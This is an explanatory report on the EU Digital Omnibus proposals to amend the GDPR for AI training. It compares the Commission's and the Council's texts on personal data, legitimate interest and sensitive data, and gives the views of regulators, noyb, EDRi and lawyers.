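# The Digital Omnibus's proposed GDPR changes for AI training, and the lobbying over them

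## How the GDPR governs AI training today

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on the use of personal data. The package would narrow the definition of personal data and name "legitimate interest", a legal ground that needs no consent, as a basis for developing and operating AI. The Commission presents it as simplifying the EU's digital rules, while the privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called the version that the member states backed in October 2026 a "digital expropriation" of Europeans.

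Neither change is law yet. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027. It must then negotiate a common text with the member states and the Commission. Until they agree, developers work under the GDPR as it has applied since 2018.

### From web pages and posts to model parameters

A developer trains an AI model by running large amounts of text, images or sound through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its outputs fit the patterns in the data. Much of this data concerns identifiable people. Some comes from web scraping, the automated copying of public pages such as news sites, forums and personal websites. Companies can also use posts on their own social networks and conversations with their own chatbots. Meta's plan for Europe covered adults' public posts and comments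 on Facebook and Instagram, as well as users' exchanges with Meta's AI features.

The fullest official guidance on how the GDPR applies to AI training is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The EDPB adopted the opinion in December 2024 because the Irish authority, which supervises Meta, had told it that the national authorities had no common position on AI models.

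Deleting a training set does not necessarily remove its personal data from the model trained on it. A model usually contains no searchable records, only parameters that encode statistical relationships, but researchers have extracted training data from some models, and users sometimes obtain it by accident. According to the EDPB, personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters in mathematical form even when the developer never meant the model to reproduce it.

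### When data counts as personal

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. In pseudonymised data, codes replace names and other direct identifiers, and linking the data to a person requires additional information that is kept separately. Data is anonymous if neither the holder nor anyone else could identify anyone it relates to by means they are reasonably likely to use, and the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

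According to the EDPB, a trained model can qualify as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that personal data about people in the training set can be extracted directly from the model or obtained through queries, intentionally or not. A regulator may expect more testing of a publicly available model than of one that only a company's employees can use. A model that resists known attacks in testing may still be vulnerable to new ones.

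The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed the separate problem of coded data in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular after the bank's resolution in 2017. It collected comments from them, replaced their names with random codes, and passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the resolution. Only the SRB could link the codes back to people, according to the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen. Several commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The EDPS found a breach, the EU's General Court annulled that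 decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

The CJEU's official summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), describes a ruling that partly favours each side. The judges held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so the EDPS did not need to examine the comments' content, purpose or effects before treating them as information about the people who wrote them. The judges also held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data in every case or for everyone. Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying the people concerned, in which case the data is not personal for that recipient.

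This does not help the party that shares the data. The SRB's duty to tell commenters who would receive their data arose when it collected their comments, and it knew then who had written them. It therefore had to inform them before the transfer, whether or not the comments counted as personal data once Deloitte held them. The Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back.

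Chiara's *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (2025) reads the judgment to mean that the same file can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but that law is worded so similarly to the GDPR that the reasoning carries over directly, according to PayTechLaw's *Milestone in Data Protection*. An AI developer that receives coded patient records from a hospital, but not the key, may therefore be able to argue that its copy falls outside the GDPR, while the hospital must still tell the patients about the sharing. The argument is much weaker for scraped pages and public posts, which often contain names or enough detail to identify someone.

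### The legitimate interest test

Whoever decides why and how personal data is used is a "controller", and a controller needs one of the legal bases in Article 6. Consent is one of them, but a developer can hardly obtain it from everyone in a very large dataset. Developers therefore turn to Article 6(1)(f), which allows them to use data without consent if the use is necessary for a legitimate interest and the rights of the people concerned do not override that interest. The EDPB accepts that this basis can support AI training and ranks it equally with consent. The controller must work through three steps and document them before it starts using the data.

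A developer relying on legitimate interests first names an interest that is lawful, precisely described, and real rather than speculative. This is rarely the hardest step. Developing a conversational assistant or a fraud detection system can qualify, and the Court of Justice has accepted that a purely commercial interest may be legitimate.

The next test is whether training on the data is necessary. The training must serve the stated purpose, and there must be no less intrusive method reasonably available that would work just as well. If a developer could reach the same goal with a model that involves no personal data, it cannot rely on this legal basis. The amount of personal data also matters, which is difficult for AI developers because they generally want as much data as they can get.

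The last step is the balancing test, which weighs the controller's interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. Financial data, location data and data about children weigh heavily. Scraping counts against a developer because it indiscriminately collects large amounts of data about many people, and the EDPB adds that people who feel watched may start to censor themselves. The result also depends heavily on whether people could reasonably expect the use when they supplied the data, and a paragraph in a privacy policy is not enough to show that they could.

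A developer whose interests seem to be outweighed in the balancing test can add safeguards. It might replace real names with invented ones, wait between collecting the data and training on it so that people can exercise their rights, respect websites' signals against scraping, or let people opt out without giving a reason. These measures count in the developer's favor only where they go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

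The Court of Justice had given developers some cause for worry in 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority about personalised advertising. The judges did not rule out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest, but they doubted that it could outweigh users' interests, given the scale and impact of the data use and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it.

When a controller relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 also gives people a right to object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The controller must then stop using the person's data unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The timing of an objection is important in AI training because a developer can remove a person's posts from a dataset before training far more easily than it can remove their traces from a finished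 model.

Article 9 sets a stricter rule for special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity, political opinions or sexuality. It prohibits the use of this data unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public", but not legitimate interest. The Court of Justice reads "manifestly made public" narrowly, requiring that the person intended, by a clear affirmative act, to open the data to the general public. The Court has also held that if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Read literally, that ruling would prohibit most training on web pages or social media posts.

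### Meta's training on public posts

Meta told its European users in June 2024 that it would start training AI on their public posts on 26 June. It postponed the plan after objections from the Irish Data Protection Commission and others, and the Irish commission then asked the EDPB for the opinion described above. Meta revised the plan to include partial removal of identifying details and a right to object, and announced on 14 April 2025 that training would begin on 27 May. The Irish commission did not forbid the revised plan, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

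The consumer advice centre of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the court's reasons relevant to every company that wants to train AI on user or customer data. The application covered only public posts, so the court did not rule on chats with Meta's AI.

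The judges found Meta's interest in building an assistant adapted to regional customs specific enough. The consumer centre argued that the processing was not necessary because Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only the chats, and that Meta had not justified each item of data. The judges saw no alternative that was reliable enough. They thought no developer could justify each item, so requiring it would defeat the EDPB's acceptance of legitimate interest as a basis for training.

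The balancing was closer than the outcome suggests. In Meta's favour, the posts were already public and open to search engines, and users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private. But the judges held that users could have expected AI training only for material posted from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta first announced. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the Hamburg data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, who spoke at the hearing, also considered training on posts from after mid-2024 legally possible. But he saw a fundamental difference between improving an existing service and building a separate model that anyone can use. For older posts, the judges relied on users' chance to object and on the EU's declared aim of leading in trustworthy AI, which they thought strengthened Meta's interest.

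That reasoning does not cover people who appear in someone else's posts. A person in a friend's public photograph could not object on the friend's behalf, and nobody could object for the accounts of schools or clubs. The judges acknowledged this gap but accepted it because they saw only a slight risk of concrete harm.

The judges found it harder to reconcile the training with Article 9, which generally prohibits processing sensitive data. They found that the dataset would certainly contain such data, and that the exception for data made public covers only what people disclose about themselves. For people whose data was disclosed by others, the judges relied on a 2019 ruling on search engines, in which the Court of Justice had made the prohibition depend on a request from the person affected. They concluded that the prohibition does not apply to untargeted AI training until the person affected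 asks for their data to be removed. They conceded that this question might have to go to the Court of Justice in full proceedings, because they could not refer it in urgent ones.

Moos (2025), a German data protection lawyer, described this part of the ruling as on "thin ice" in slides for a legal conference, although he agreed with the wish to limit Article 9. By his account, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein took a different view. On 12 August 2025, that court rejected a similar application from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because SOMI had waited too long after the April announcement. PPC Land stresses that the judges did not find the training lawful. They did find that Meta's systems inevitably take in children's data when adults post it. Because the court decided the case on urgency, its remarks on the substance carry less authority than a decision on the merits would.

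Meta has since changed its terms again. Cole (2026) reported in October, in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, that people in the EU and the UK can still object "for now" to certain uses of their data for AI.

### Open questions in November 2025

When the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, AI companies already relied widely on legitimate interest, but, as Cornelißen notes, the practice was legally contested. They could cite an EDPB opinion that requires case-by-case assessment, and a Cologne judgment that was final only in urgent proceedings, where Meta had only to show that its version of the facts was more likely than not. Their position was weakest on Article 9, which the EDPB had expressly left out of its analysis, so the most detailed reasoning in Meta's favour on this point was the Cologne court's own.

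It was also unsettled when a model itself contains personal data. Moos reported the Schleswig-Holstein court's view that personal data in a model's output must also be in the model, but he regarded the question as open. If a developer trains a model unlawfully and then shows that it is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it. If the model still contains personal data, a company that deploys someone else's model should check whether it was trained lawfully, and a regulator that finds a breach can order the developer to erase the dataset or, where that is proportionate, the model.

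## What the Commission proposed and what the Council changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed legislation on questions that regulators and courts had so far handled case by case. Its proposal would define when coded data stops being personal, and would give AI developers a written legal basis and a new exception for sensitive data. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own version on 21 October 2026. That version leaves the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged and keeps the AI provisions. It gives people a weaker right to object than the Commission had proposed, but holds developers to a stricter rule on sensitive data.

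Cyprus chaired the Council's talks until the end of June 2026, when Ireland took over. Cyprus removed the article on AI from the drafts it circulated, and Ireland restored it in its own.

### The definition of personal data

The Commission would keep the current wording of Article 4(1) and add three sentences, which the law firm William Fry set beside the existing law in a December 2025 comparison. Under the first, information would not become personal data for everyone just because one organisation can identify the person it relates to. The second, which is the central one, provides that information "shall not be personal for a given entity where that entity cannot identify" the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. Under the third, information would not become personal for its holder "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person.

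An organisation that cannot link information to anyone would have no GDPR duties for it. It would need no legal basis to use the information, and nobody could object to the use or ask for a copy. Whether the GDPR applies therefore depends largely on what "reasonably likely" means. The Commission explained the term in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of an EU law. The recital excludes means of identification that the law prohibits or that would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces this recital.

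William Fry reads the new sentences as codifying *EDPS v SRB*, in which the Court of Justice held that coded data is not necessarily personal for a recipient without the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor disagrees and thinks the sentences "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The Commission also proposed a new Article 41a, which would let it specify when pseudonymised data no longer counts as personal for certain organisations. It would do this through implementing acts, which are detailed, binding rules that do not go through the full legislative procedure. A company could then use the Commission's criteria to demonstrate that its data cannot be traced back to anyone.

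Most member states wanted neither change. The Cypriot presidency's draft of 20 February 2026 dropped the new definition. It also dropped the Commission's new power, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The presidency instead used a recital to ask the EDPB to write guidelines. Some governments wanted a rule in the articles, and in April the presidency offered one, Article 29a. It placed the article among the duties of controllers rather than the definitions.

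The presidency defended this choice in a note of 11 June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). It conceded that a definition tied to each holder could relieve companies of various obligations. But it argued that whether data was personal would then depend on each company's capabilities and internal arrangements, which supervisors would find considerably harder to check.

### The Council's rule on pseudonymised data

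The rule is now Article 25a in the agreed text. According to Cornelißen, under it pseudonymised data is not personal for a third party that cannot identify the person behind it. This restores much of what the Commission wanted, but only for pseudonymised data, whereas the Commission's wording would cover any information.

Under the Council's text, a third party that passes the data to someone who can identify the people in it is again processing personal data. Under the Commission's recital, the transfer would make the data personal only for the new recipient. The Council also adds that anyone who processes data on another organisation's behalf remains under the GDPR, whether or not they hold the key.

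The EDPB takes over the task, which the Commission had reserved for itself, of explaining what pseudonymisation and anonymisation must look like in practice. The June draft gave it six months, down from twelve, to issue a formal opinion. The presidency preferred an opinion to guidelines because an opinion would form part of the GDPR's "consistency mechanism", the procedure through which national authorities align their decisions. The opinion would not bind companies or national authorities, but the presidency noted that it could ultimately lead to a binding EDPB decision in a particular case.

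### Legitimate interest as a basis for AI

Article 88c is the Commission's main provision on AI. It would let a controller that needs personal data "in the context of the development and operation" of an AI system or model rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), "where appropriate". Because the article includes operation, it would cover a chatbot's handling of personal details in users' questions as well as its training. The use would still have to be necessary, and the controller could not rely on its interest where the person's rights override it, particularly if that person is a child.

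The basis would not be available "where other Union or national laws explicitly require consent". The ePrivacy Directive, for instance, generally requires consent before a company reads information stored on someone's device. A developer that wanted to collect training data from people's phones would therefore still need their consent.

Under the Commission's conditions, developers would have to limit the personal data they use, from the choice of sources to training and testing, and tell people more about what they do with it. They would also have to keep a finished model from revealing data it has retained. (The article refers to protection against "non-disclosure", evidently by mistake.) People would also get an "unconditional right to object". Unlike under Article 21, they would not have to give personal grounds, and the controller could not refuse.

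Under a further recital, developers applying the balancing test should consider whether their interest benefits the people concerned and society at large, for example because they need the data to detect and remove bias. They should also consider what those people could reasonably expect, and whether the developer respects technical signals on websites that restrict the use of data for AI.

The Cypriot presidency deleted the article in April 2026 and explained why in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April. Data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest, so the presidency thought repeating this would add no legal certainty. Several governments objected to putting a rule for one technology in a law that applies to all technologies. They also feared that singling out one legal basis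 would suggest that it ranks above the others. The presidency added that an unconditional right to object might be technically difficult to implement in AI systems.

By June the presidency had instead settled on a recital, 33a, which gives AI development as an example of a possible legitimate interest. The GDPR already treats direct marketing and network security this way. The presidency warned that a separate article could create a special regime for AI and prejudge the outcome of the balancing test.

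Ireland reversed this. noyb's *KI* (2026), published on 21 September, describes a leaked Irish draft with an AI article, now numbered 88bis. The member states approved such an article a month later. Cornelißen summarises the article as allowing the use of personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the Council also wants the Commission to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized companies.

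The article returned without the unconditional right to object. Cornelißen and noyb both say it refers instead to the ordinary right in Article 21, but they disagree about what the reference adds. Cornelißen takes it to mean that safeguards and the right to object apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. That would extend Article 21, which today gives no such right where a company relies on, say, a contract. noyb thinks the reference adds nothing, because Article 21 would apply anyway, as would the general duty in Article 24 to put the GDPR's requirements into practice.

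noyb and Cornelißen also disagree about the balancing test. noyb argues that using personal data for AI would automatically become lawful, with the companies' interests presumed to prevail. Cornelißen writes that the test remains because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), and Rudl likewise reports that Article 6 stays the legal basis. The reference to Article 6(1)(f) supports Cornelißen's reading of what the Council intended, but how authorities and courts would apply the rule is uncertain. A judge might read Article 88bis as a sign that lawmakers consider AI training generally acceptable, and give the developer's interest more weight from the start. noyb's prediction could then prove largely right even though the test remains in the law.

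### Sensitive data left in datasets and models

The Commission's other AI provision would add a point (k) to Article 9(2), lifting the prohibition on processing special category data for the development and operation of AI, subject to conditions in a new Article 9(5). The controller must first take measures to avoid collecting such data. If it still finds some in a dataset or a model, it must remove the data. If removal "requires disproportionate effort", it must instead keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

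The exception covers only residual sensitive data. Under the Commission's recital, a developer that needs health data for its purpose, as it would for a diagnostic model, must rely on the existing exceptions, such as explicit consent. The recital gives re-engineering a model to remove memorised data as an example of disproportionate effort. William Fry notes that Article 9(5) appears to limit people's right to have their data erased, since a developer could respond to a request by citing the effort involved.

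The Council kept the Commission's design here but tightened it. From April, its drafts limited the exception to "incidental and residual" processing, which excludes sensitive data that a developer set out to collect. In June, the presidency added that erasure must happen "without undue delay" and introduced the words "technically impossible". Cornelißen likewise writes that under the agreed version, a company that finds sensitive data must delete it, and may instead block it from outputs and third parties only if deletion is not technically possible.

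### One dataset under three sets of rules

Suppose a members-only forum replaces the usernames in one million posts with random codes, keeps the key that links the codes to the usernames, and gives the posts to an AI developer for the developer's own use. The developer also scrapes public posts from other websites, with their authors' names. A filter then finds 2,000 posts that reveal someone's health condition, 500 in the coded set and 1,500 in the scraped set.

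| | Law today | Commission proposal | Council position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded posts held by the developer | Personal data only if the developer can reasonably identify the authors | Same test, as part of the definition | Same test, in Article 25a |
| Scraped posts with names | Legitimate interest possible after a balancing test | Article 88c names this basis; balancing stays | Article 88bis names this basis; balancing stays |
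| An author objects | Needs personal grounds; developer can refuse for compelling reasons | Needs no grounds; developer must stop | As today |
| 1,500 scraped health posts found before training | Article 9 prohibits their use unless an exception applies | Developer must remove them, barring disproportionate effort | Developer must delete them if technically possible |
| Health details found in the trained model | No special rule for AI | Remove, or block if removal takes disproportionate effort | Remove, or block if removal is technically impossible |

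Whether the coded posts are personal data depends less on which of the three regimes applies than on whether the developer can identify the members who wrote them. Forum members write about their jobs, towns and families, and some will have told the same story under their own names on a site that the developer has scraped. If the developer can reasonably match the two versions, the coded post is personal data under all three regimes. The Commission's recital mentions cross-checking with other data as a means of identification. If no such match is feasible, the developer's copy falls outside the GDPR, including the 500 health posts, because Article 9 protects only personal data. The forum holds the key, so it keeps all its duties towards its members in either case.

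The drafts differ if the developer sends the coded posts to a contractor that can work out who wrote them. Under the Commission's version, the posts become personal data for the contractor, but the developer can still argue that they are not personal data for itself. Under the Council's version, the developer is processing personal data when it sends the posts, and needs a legal basis. The Council's version would also keep the developer under the GDPR throughout if it were building a search assistant on the forum's behalf rather than a product of its own.

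For the named posts, the two versions differ mainly on the right to object. Under the Commission's proposal, an author could have her posts taken out simply because she dislikes AI training. The Council's version would require her to explain what in her own situation justifies the request, and the developer could contest it. Developers could still offer an opt-out that requires no reasons, as some do now to improve their chances in the balancing test, but they would not have to.

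The Court of Justice's ruling on mixed datasets means the 1,500 scraped health posts can currently put the whole collection at risk. Both drafts would remove that risk for a developer that filtered its sources beforehand. The developer would delete the 1,500 posts, which is easy before training, and use the rest.

If the health details are discovered only after training, the Commission's text allows the developer to leave them in the model and filter the outputs, provided that removing them would mean re-engineering the model. Retraining without the posts might be expensive, but it is not technically impossible, so the Council's text, read literally, could require it. The wording leaves open whether a regulator would insist on retraining over a few hundred posts.

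### The vote and the next steps

The Council had expected to agree its position at the end of June 2026. AAVIT, a Czech trade association that welcomed the delay, reports in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the item was taken off the agenda after eight governments led by Germany asked for more time. A separate proposal to amend the AI Act moved faster and, according to Cornelißen, has been in force since July.

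The member states reached agreement on 21 October, and the Council published the text, ST 14756/2026, the next day. It runs to 179 pages and also covers cookies, data breaches and the sharing of industrial data (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

Accounts of Germany's vote conflict. Rudl reports that Germany voted against the Council's position, together with Austria and Estonia, while noyb writes that the Council approved the AI rules "with the support of Germany". Judging by its stated positions, Germany probably favoured the AI article but voted against the package as a whole, in which case both accounts may be right. The German objections on record mostly concern other parts of the package. Rudl mentions the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, and Cornelißen mentions the protection of trade secrets. On AI, noyb reported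 in September that the German government wanted to go further than the Irish draft and restrict people's rights to information and correction against AI companies.

Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees share the file and published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. The report largely preserves the safeguards for individual rights and automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament's position is due in February 2027.

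## How regulators, privacy groups and lawyers judge the changes

The most detailed official assessment of the Commission's proposal is Joint Opinion 2/2026, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopted on 10 February 2026 after the Commission formally consulted them. They support parts of the package, such as a higher threshold for reporting data breaches. But they urge lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data. They also consider the article on AI unnecessary and want a tighter exception for sensitive data. Parliament and the Council do not have to follow this advice.

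The joint opinion and most of the legal commentary cover only the Commission's text. Law firms and privacy groups began writing that commentary in November 2025. The sharpest criticism of the Council's October position comes from noyb.

### Codifying the case law or going beyond it

The Commission says it is only clarifying the law. Agence Europe's *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data* reports its assurance that the changes are "targeted modifications" and leave the GDPR's core intact. If so, the new sentences in the definition of personal data should match the Court of Justice's ruling on coded data in *EDPS v SRB*.

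The regulators think the third sentence, which disregards what a "potential subsequent recipient" could find out, contradicts that judgment. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* (2026) quotes their reasoning. The Court had confirmed that non-personal data can become personal when someone makes it available to a recipient who has the means to identify people. It is then personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the party that supplied it. The regulators fear that companies would exploit the new definition by separating their operations on paper, so that one unit works with the data while another holds the means to identify people.

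The regulators have the stronger argument on this point. Under the Commission's own recital, the data is personal only for the new recipient, even after a transfer. This weakens a possible defence of the sentence, that the word "potential" covers only recipients who might exist one day, not those to whom the holder actually sends the data.

In Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026), lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs defend the rest of the definition. They reject the charge that the Commission picked one element out of one judgment, and cite five other cases in which they see the same approach. One is *Breyer* (2016), where the Court asked whether a website operator had a realistic legal way to identify the visitor behind an IP address. The lawyers concede that the third sentence creates uncertainty and could harm data protection, but they regard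 this as a drafting problem that doesn't justify dropping the whole change.

Other practitioners read the change as codifying existing law. *Digital omnibus a victory for technology or commerciality*, an article on the legal publishing site Mondaq, calls it "arguably a clarification point". The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, listed it among the proposals most likely to be adopted, but the Council has since left the definition unchanged.

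Privacy groups object that protection would vary from company to company. noyb's *GDPR Reform Draft Analysis v2* (2025), which covers a draft leaked before the Commission published its proposal, calls this approach "subjective". noyb considers the company-by-company test an expansive reading of the case law. It thinks the draft clearly conflicts with the case law by counting only the techniques that the particular company is likely to use and by ignoring later recipients. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, opposes any change to the definition. Its *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* argues that a test centred on the controller would miss modern ways of identifying people, such as drawing inferences from data or linking datasets.

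However, the law already allows some variation between companies, because the Court accepted it in *EDPS v SRB*. EDRi's statement that pseudonymised data "remain personal data under the GDPR" is too broad after that judgment. The legal scholar Barczentewicz (2026) writes in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse* that the EDPB, in its new guidelines on anonymisation, also accepts for the first time that whether information is anonymous depends on who holds or uses it. Barczentewicz supports the Commission's definition but now considers the fight over it mostly symbolic.

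The dispute over "singling out" is harder to resolve. A company that doesn't know a person's name can still use a persistent identifier to recognise their phone or browser every time, build a profile and treat them accordingly. The regulators complain that the proposal overlooks this, as the law firm Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes* (2026) notes. The Squire Patton Boggs lawyers agree that a narrow focus on identification might not cover such cases, and suggest building on the GDPR's recital 26, which already mentions singling out. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which has also published Barczentewicz's comments on the proposal, disagrees, arguing that such broad readings have made the GDPR a "law of everything" because they cover identifiers even when the company has no realistic means of finding the individual behind them.

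There is also a dispute about who should set the criteria for pseudonymised data. Under the proposed Article 41a, the Commission would set them after an EDPB opinion delivered within eight weeks. The regulators object that the Commission could in effect change the scope of data protection law, which they think is a task for independent authorities under the control of the courts. Barczentewicz finds the EDPB's guidance too vague to be useful and would give the Commission more power. He wants compliance with the Commission's criteria to create a strong presumption of compliance with the law, whereas the proposal would count it only as "an element" in showing that data cannot be traced back to people.

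Much of this criticism no longer applies to the Council's version, which omits the new definition and the Commission's power over pseudonymised data. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, written about an early Council draft, describes the removal of the new definition as a welcome and important step but says the package still carries dangerous risks. The objection to uneven protection still partly applies, because Article 25a also makes the status of pseudonymised data depend on who holds it.

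Comparing the proposed wording with past judgments does not settle whether a narrower definition would be lawful, because lawmakers may change a regulation after the Court of Justice has interpreted it, as long as they respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. noyb thinks the new definition would probably conflict with Article 8 of the Charter, which protects personal data. Only the Court could give a binding answer, normally after the law had been adopted and challenged.

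### Whether the GDPR needs an article on AI

The EDPB and EDPS consider Article 88c unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 already accepts that legitimate interest can support AI development in some cases. Agence Europe traces the Commission's AI changes to the same opinion, so the regulators and the Commission disagree more about whether to write this position into the GDPR than about the current law. If lawmakers keep the article, the regulators want it to refer explicitly to the three steps of the legitimate interest test. According to PPC Land, they also want to move the unconditional right to object into Article 21, alongside the ordinary right to object.

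Several practitioners likewise expect little change. *Digital Omnibus: No Relief for Data Protection in AI* (2026) finds limited practical value in the proposed article, since companies would still have to assess what data they use, for what purpose and at what risk to people. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the article "clarifies, but it does not transform".

EDRi fears that a special provision, even if unnecessary, would make large-scale reuse of data for AI look inherently legitimate. If lawmakers keep it, EDRi wants them to state that it creates no presumption of legitimacy, and that scraping personal data from public pages does not automatically pass the test. Latvia, in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) compiled in March, was among the governments that objected to rules for a single technology.

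Max Schrems, the privacy activist who chairs noyb, goes much further. When the Irish draft leaked in September, The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quoted his warning that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI corporations. After the Council's vote in October, he spoke of "digital expropriation". The European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE) also opposed the Irish draft in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), arguing that large technology companies could exploit students' and teachers' data.

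noyb makes two claims about the Council's version that need separate treatment. One is that processing personal data in the context of AI would automatically be lawful. The Commission's article does not support this reading, because it covers only "necessary" uses and keeps the balancing test. In February, noyb itself highlighted the regulators' view that companies would still have to carry out the three-step test under Article 88c. The Council's article keeps the balancing test too, as Cornelißen notes.

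noyb's other claim, that AI companies' profits would "typically" prevail over people's privacy, is a prediction about how authorities and courts would do the balancing. The authorities show no sign of treating the outcome as automatic. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), adopted three weeks after the Council's vote, they insist on all three conditions and warn controllers not to choose this legal basis automatically. But the guidelines interpret today's GDPR and do not bind judges, and the Cologne court has already counted the EU's ambitions for AI in Meta's favour.

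noyb is on stronger ground when it warns about the article's reach. It points out that the Council's version would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, as well as chats and posts from decades ago. The Commission's article likewise contains no limit based on the age of the data or on any relationship with the person. Such facts would matter only in the balancing test, where people's reasonable expectations count. Someone who posted on a forum in 2005 could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on the post.

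Supporters say Article 88c would provide legal certainty. It would make it very hard to argue that legitimate interest is never available for AI. A developer would still not know in advance whether its own dataset passes the balancing test, which is usually the harder question. Barczentewicz describes Article 88c as a clarification and expects the exception for sensitive data to make more difference.

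### Objections, deletion and sensitive data

People can object to the use of their data only if they know about it. Meta could notify its own users, but a developer that scrapes the web has no relationship with most of the people whose data it collects. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it opened for public consultation in July, acknowledge that scraping often happens without people's knowledge. They also accept that a developer may not have to inform each person if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

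Suppose a sports club's website lists a member's name, age and injuries. To object, she would have to find out which developers had scraped the page, write to each of them, and give enough detail for them to tell her entry from those of people with the same name. The Commission's version, unlike the Council's, would let her object without giving reasons, but that would help her only after she had done all this. The Commission's article also calls for "enhanced transparency" without specifying what developers must tell people or how.

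Measures that developers take on their own initiative may therefore protect more people than individual objections, because they also protect people who never learn that a developer visited a page containing their data. The EDPB suggests that developers define precisely what they collect, filter out some categories of data, and skip websites that clearly oppose scraping or that by their nature contain certain types of data. After collection, developers could replace some real data with synthetic data.

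ztfr.eu considers the right to object "largely theoretical" once a model has been trained, because there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution from it. This problem already exists under today's GDPR, and neither version solves it. It also matters whether the model counts as personal data. PPC Land cites 2025 research from the University of Tübingen, which concluded that large language models do because they memorise training information. The EDPB decides this case by case.

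The regulators are more favourable to the exception for sensitive data than to the other AI provision. They acknowledge that developers cannot always keep such data out, and welcome an exception for "incidental and residual" processing. But they want the article itself to state the conditions clearly. They say a developer that leaves sensitive data in place should have to document its efforts to remove it, taking into account the latest technology and the effect on the people concerned, and should maintain safeguards throughout the system's life.

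Barczentewicz thinks this exception may be the Commission's most immediately consequential reform. He argues that because no filter catches everything, without the exception developers must either guarantee that they have excluded all sensitive data or abandon AI training in the EU. His argument follows from a literal reading of the Court's ruling on mixed datasets, but it overstates the choice developers have faced in practice. The Cologne court refused to stop Meta's training even though the dataset was certain to contain sensitive data.

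EDRi opposes any new exception to Article 9. If lawmakers add one anyway, it asks them to let developers keep sensitive data only if removal is technically impossible, "rather than merely burdensome". The Council's version uses this stricter test, so EDRi's criticism of the "disproportionate effort" limit applies mainly to the Commission's text.

That limit could also give developers a reason to look late. A developer that discovers a health record only after training has a better case for leaving it there, because removing it takes far more effort by then. The Commission's article requires measures to avoid collecting sensitive data, but the duty to remove it begins only when the controller "identifies" it, and the article sets no standard for how thoroughly to search. The documentation that the regulators want would help, because an authority could then check what the developer had done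 before training. The courts would ultimately decide how much effort is disproportionate and when removal is technically impossible.

### Large platforms or European firms

noyb expects the largest companies to gain most from the AI article. Google, Meta and Microsoft have collected data for decades and have the money to train models on it, while most European firms have neither comparable data nor comparable capital. noyb adds that data collected by European companies could flow to AI providers in the US or China if those companies use foreign platforms to process it. In February, noyb had also argued that many of the Commission's changes would make the law more complex, which would help big technology companies and specialised law firms.

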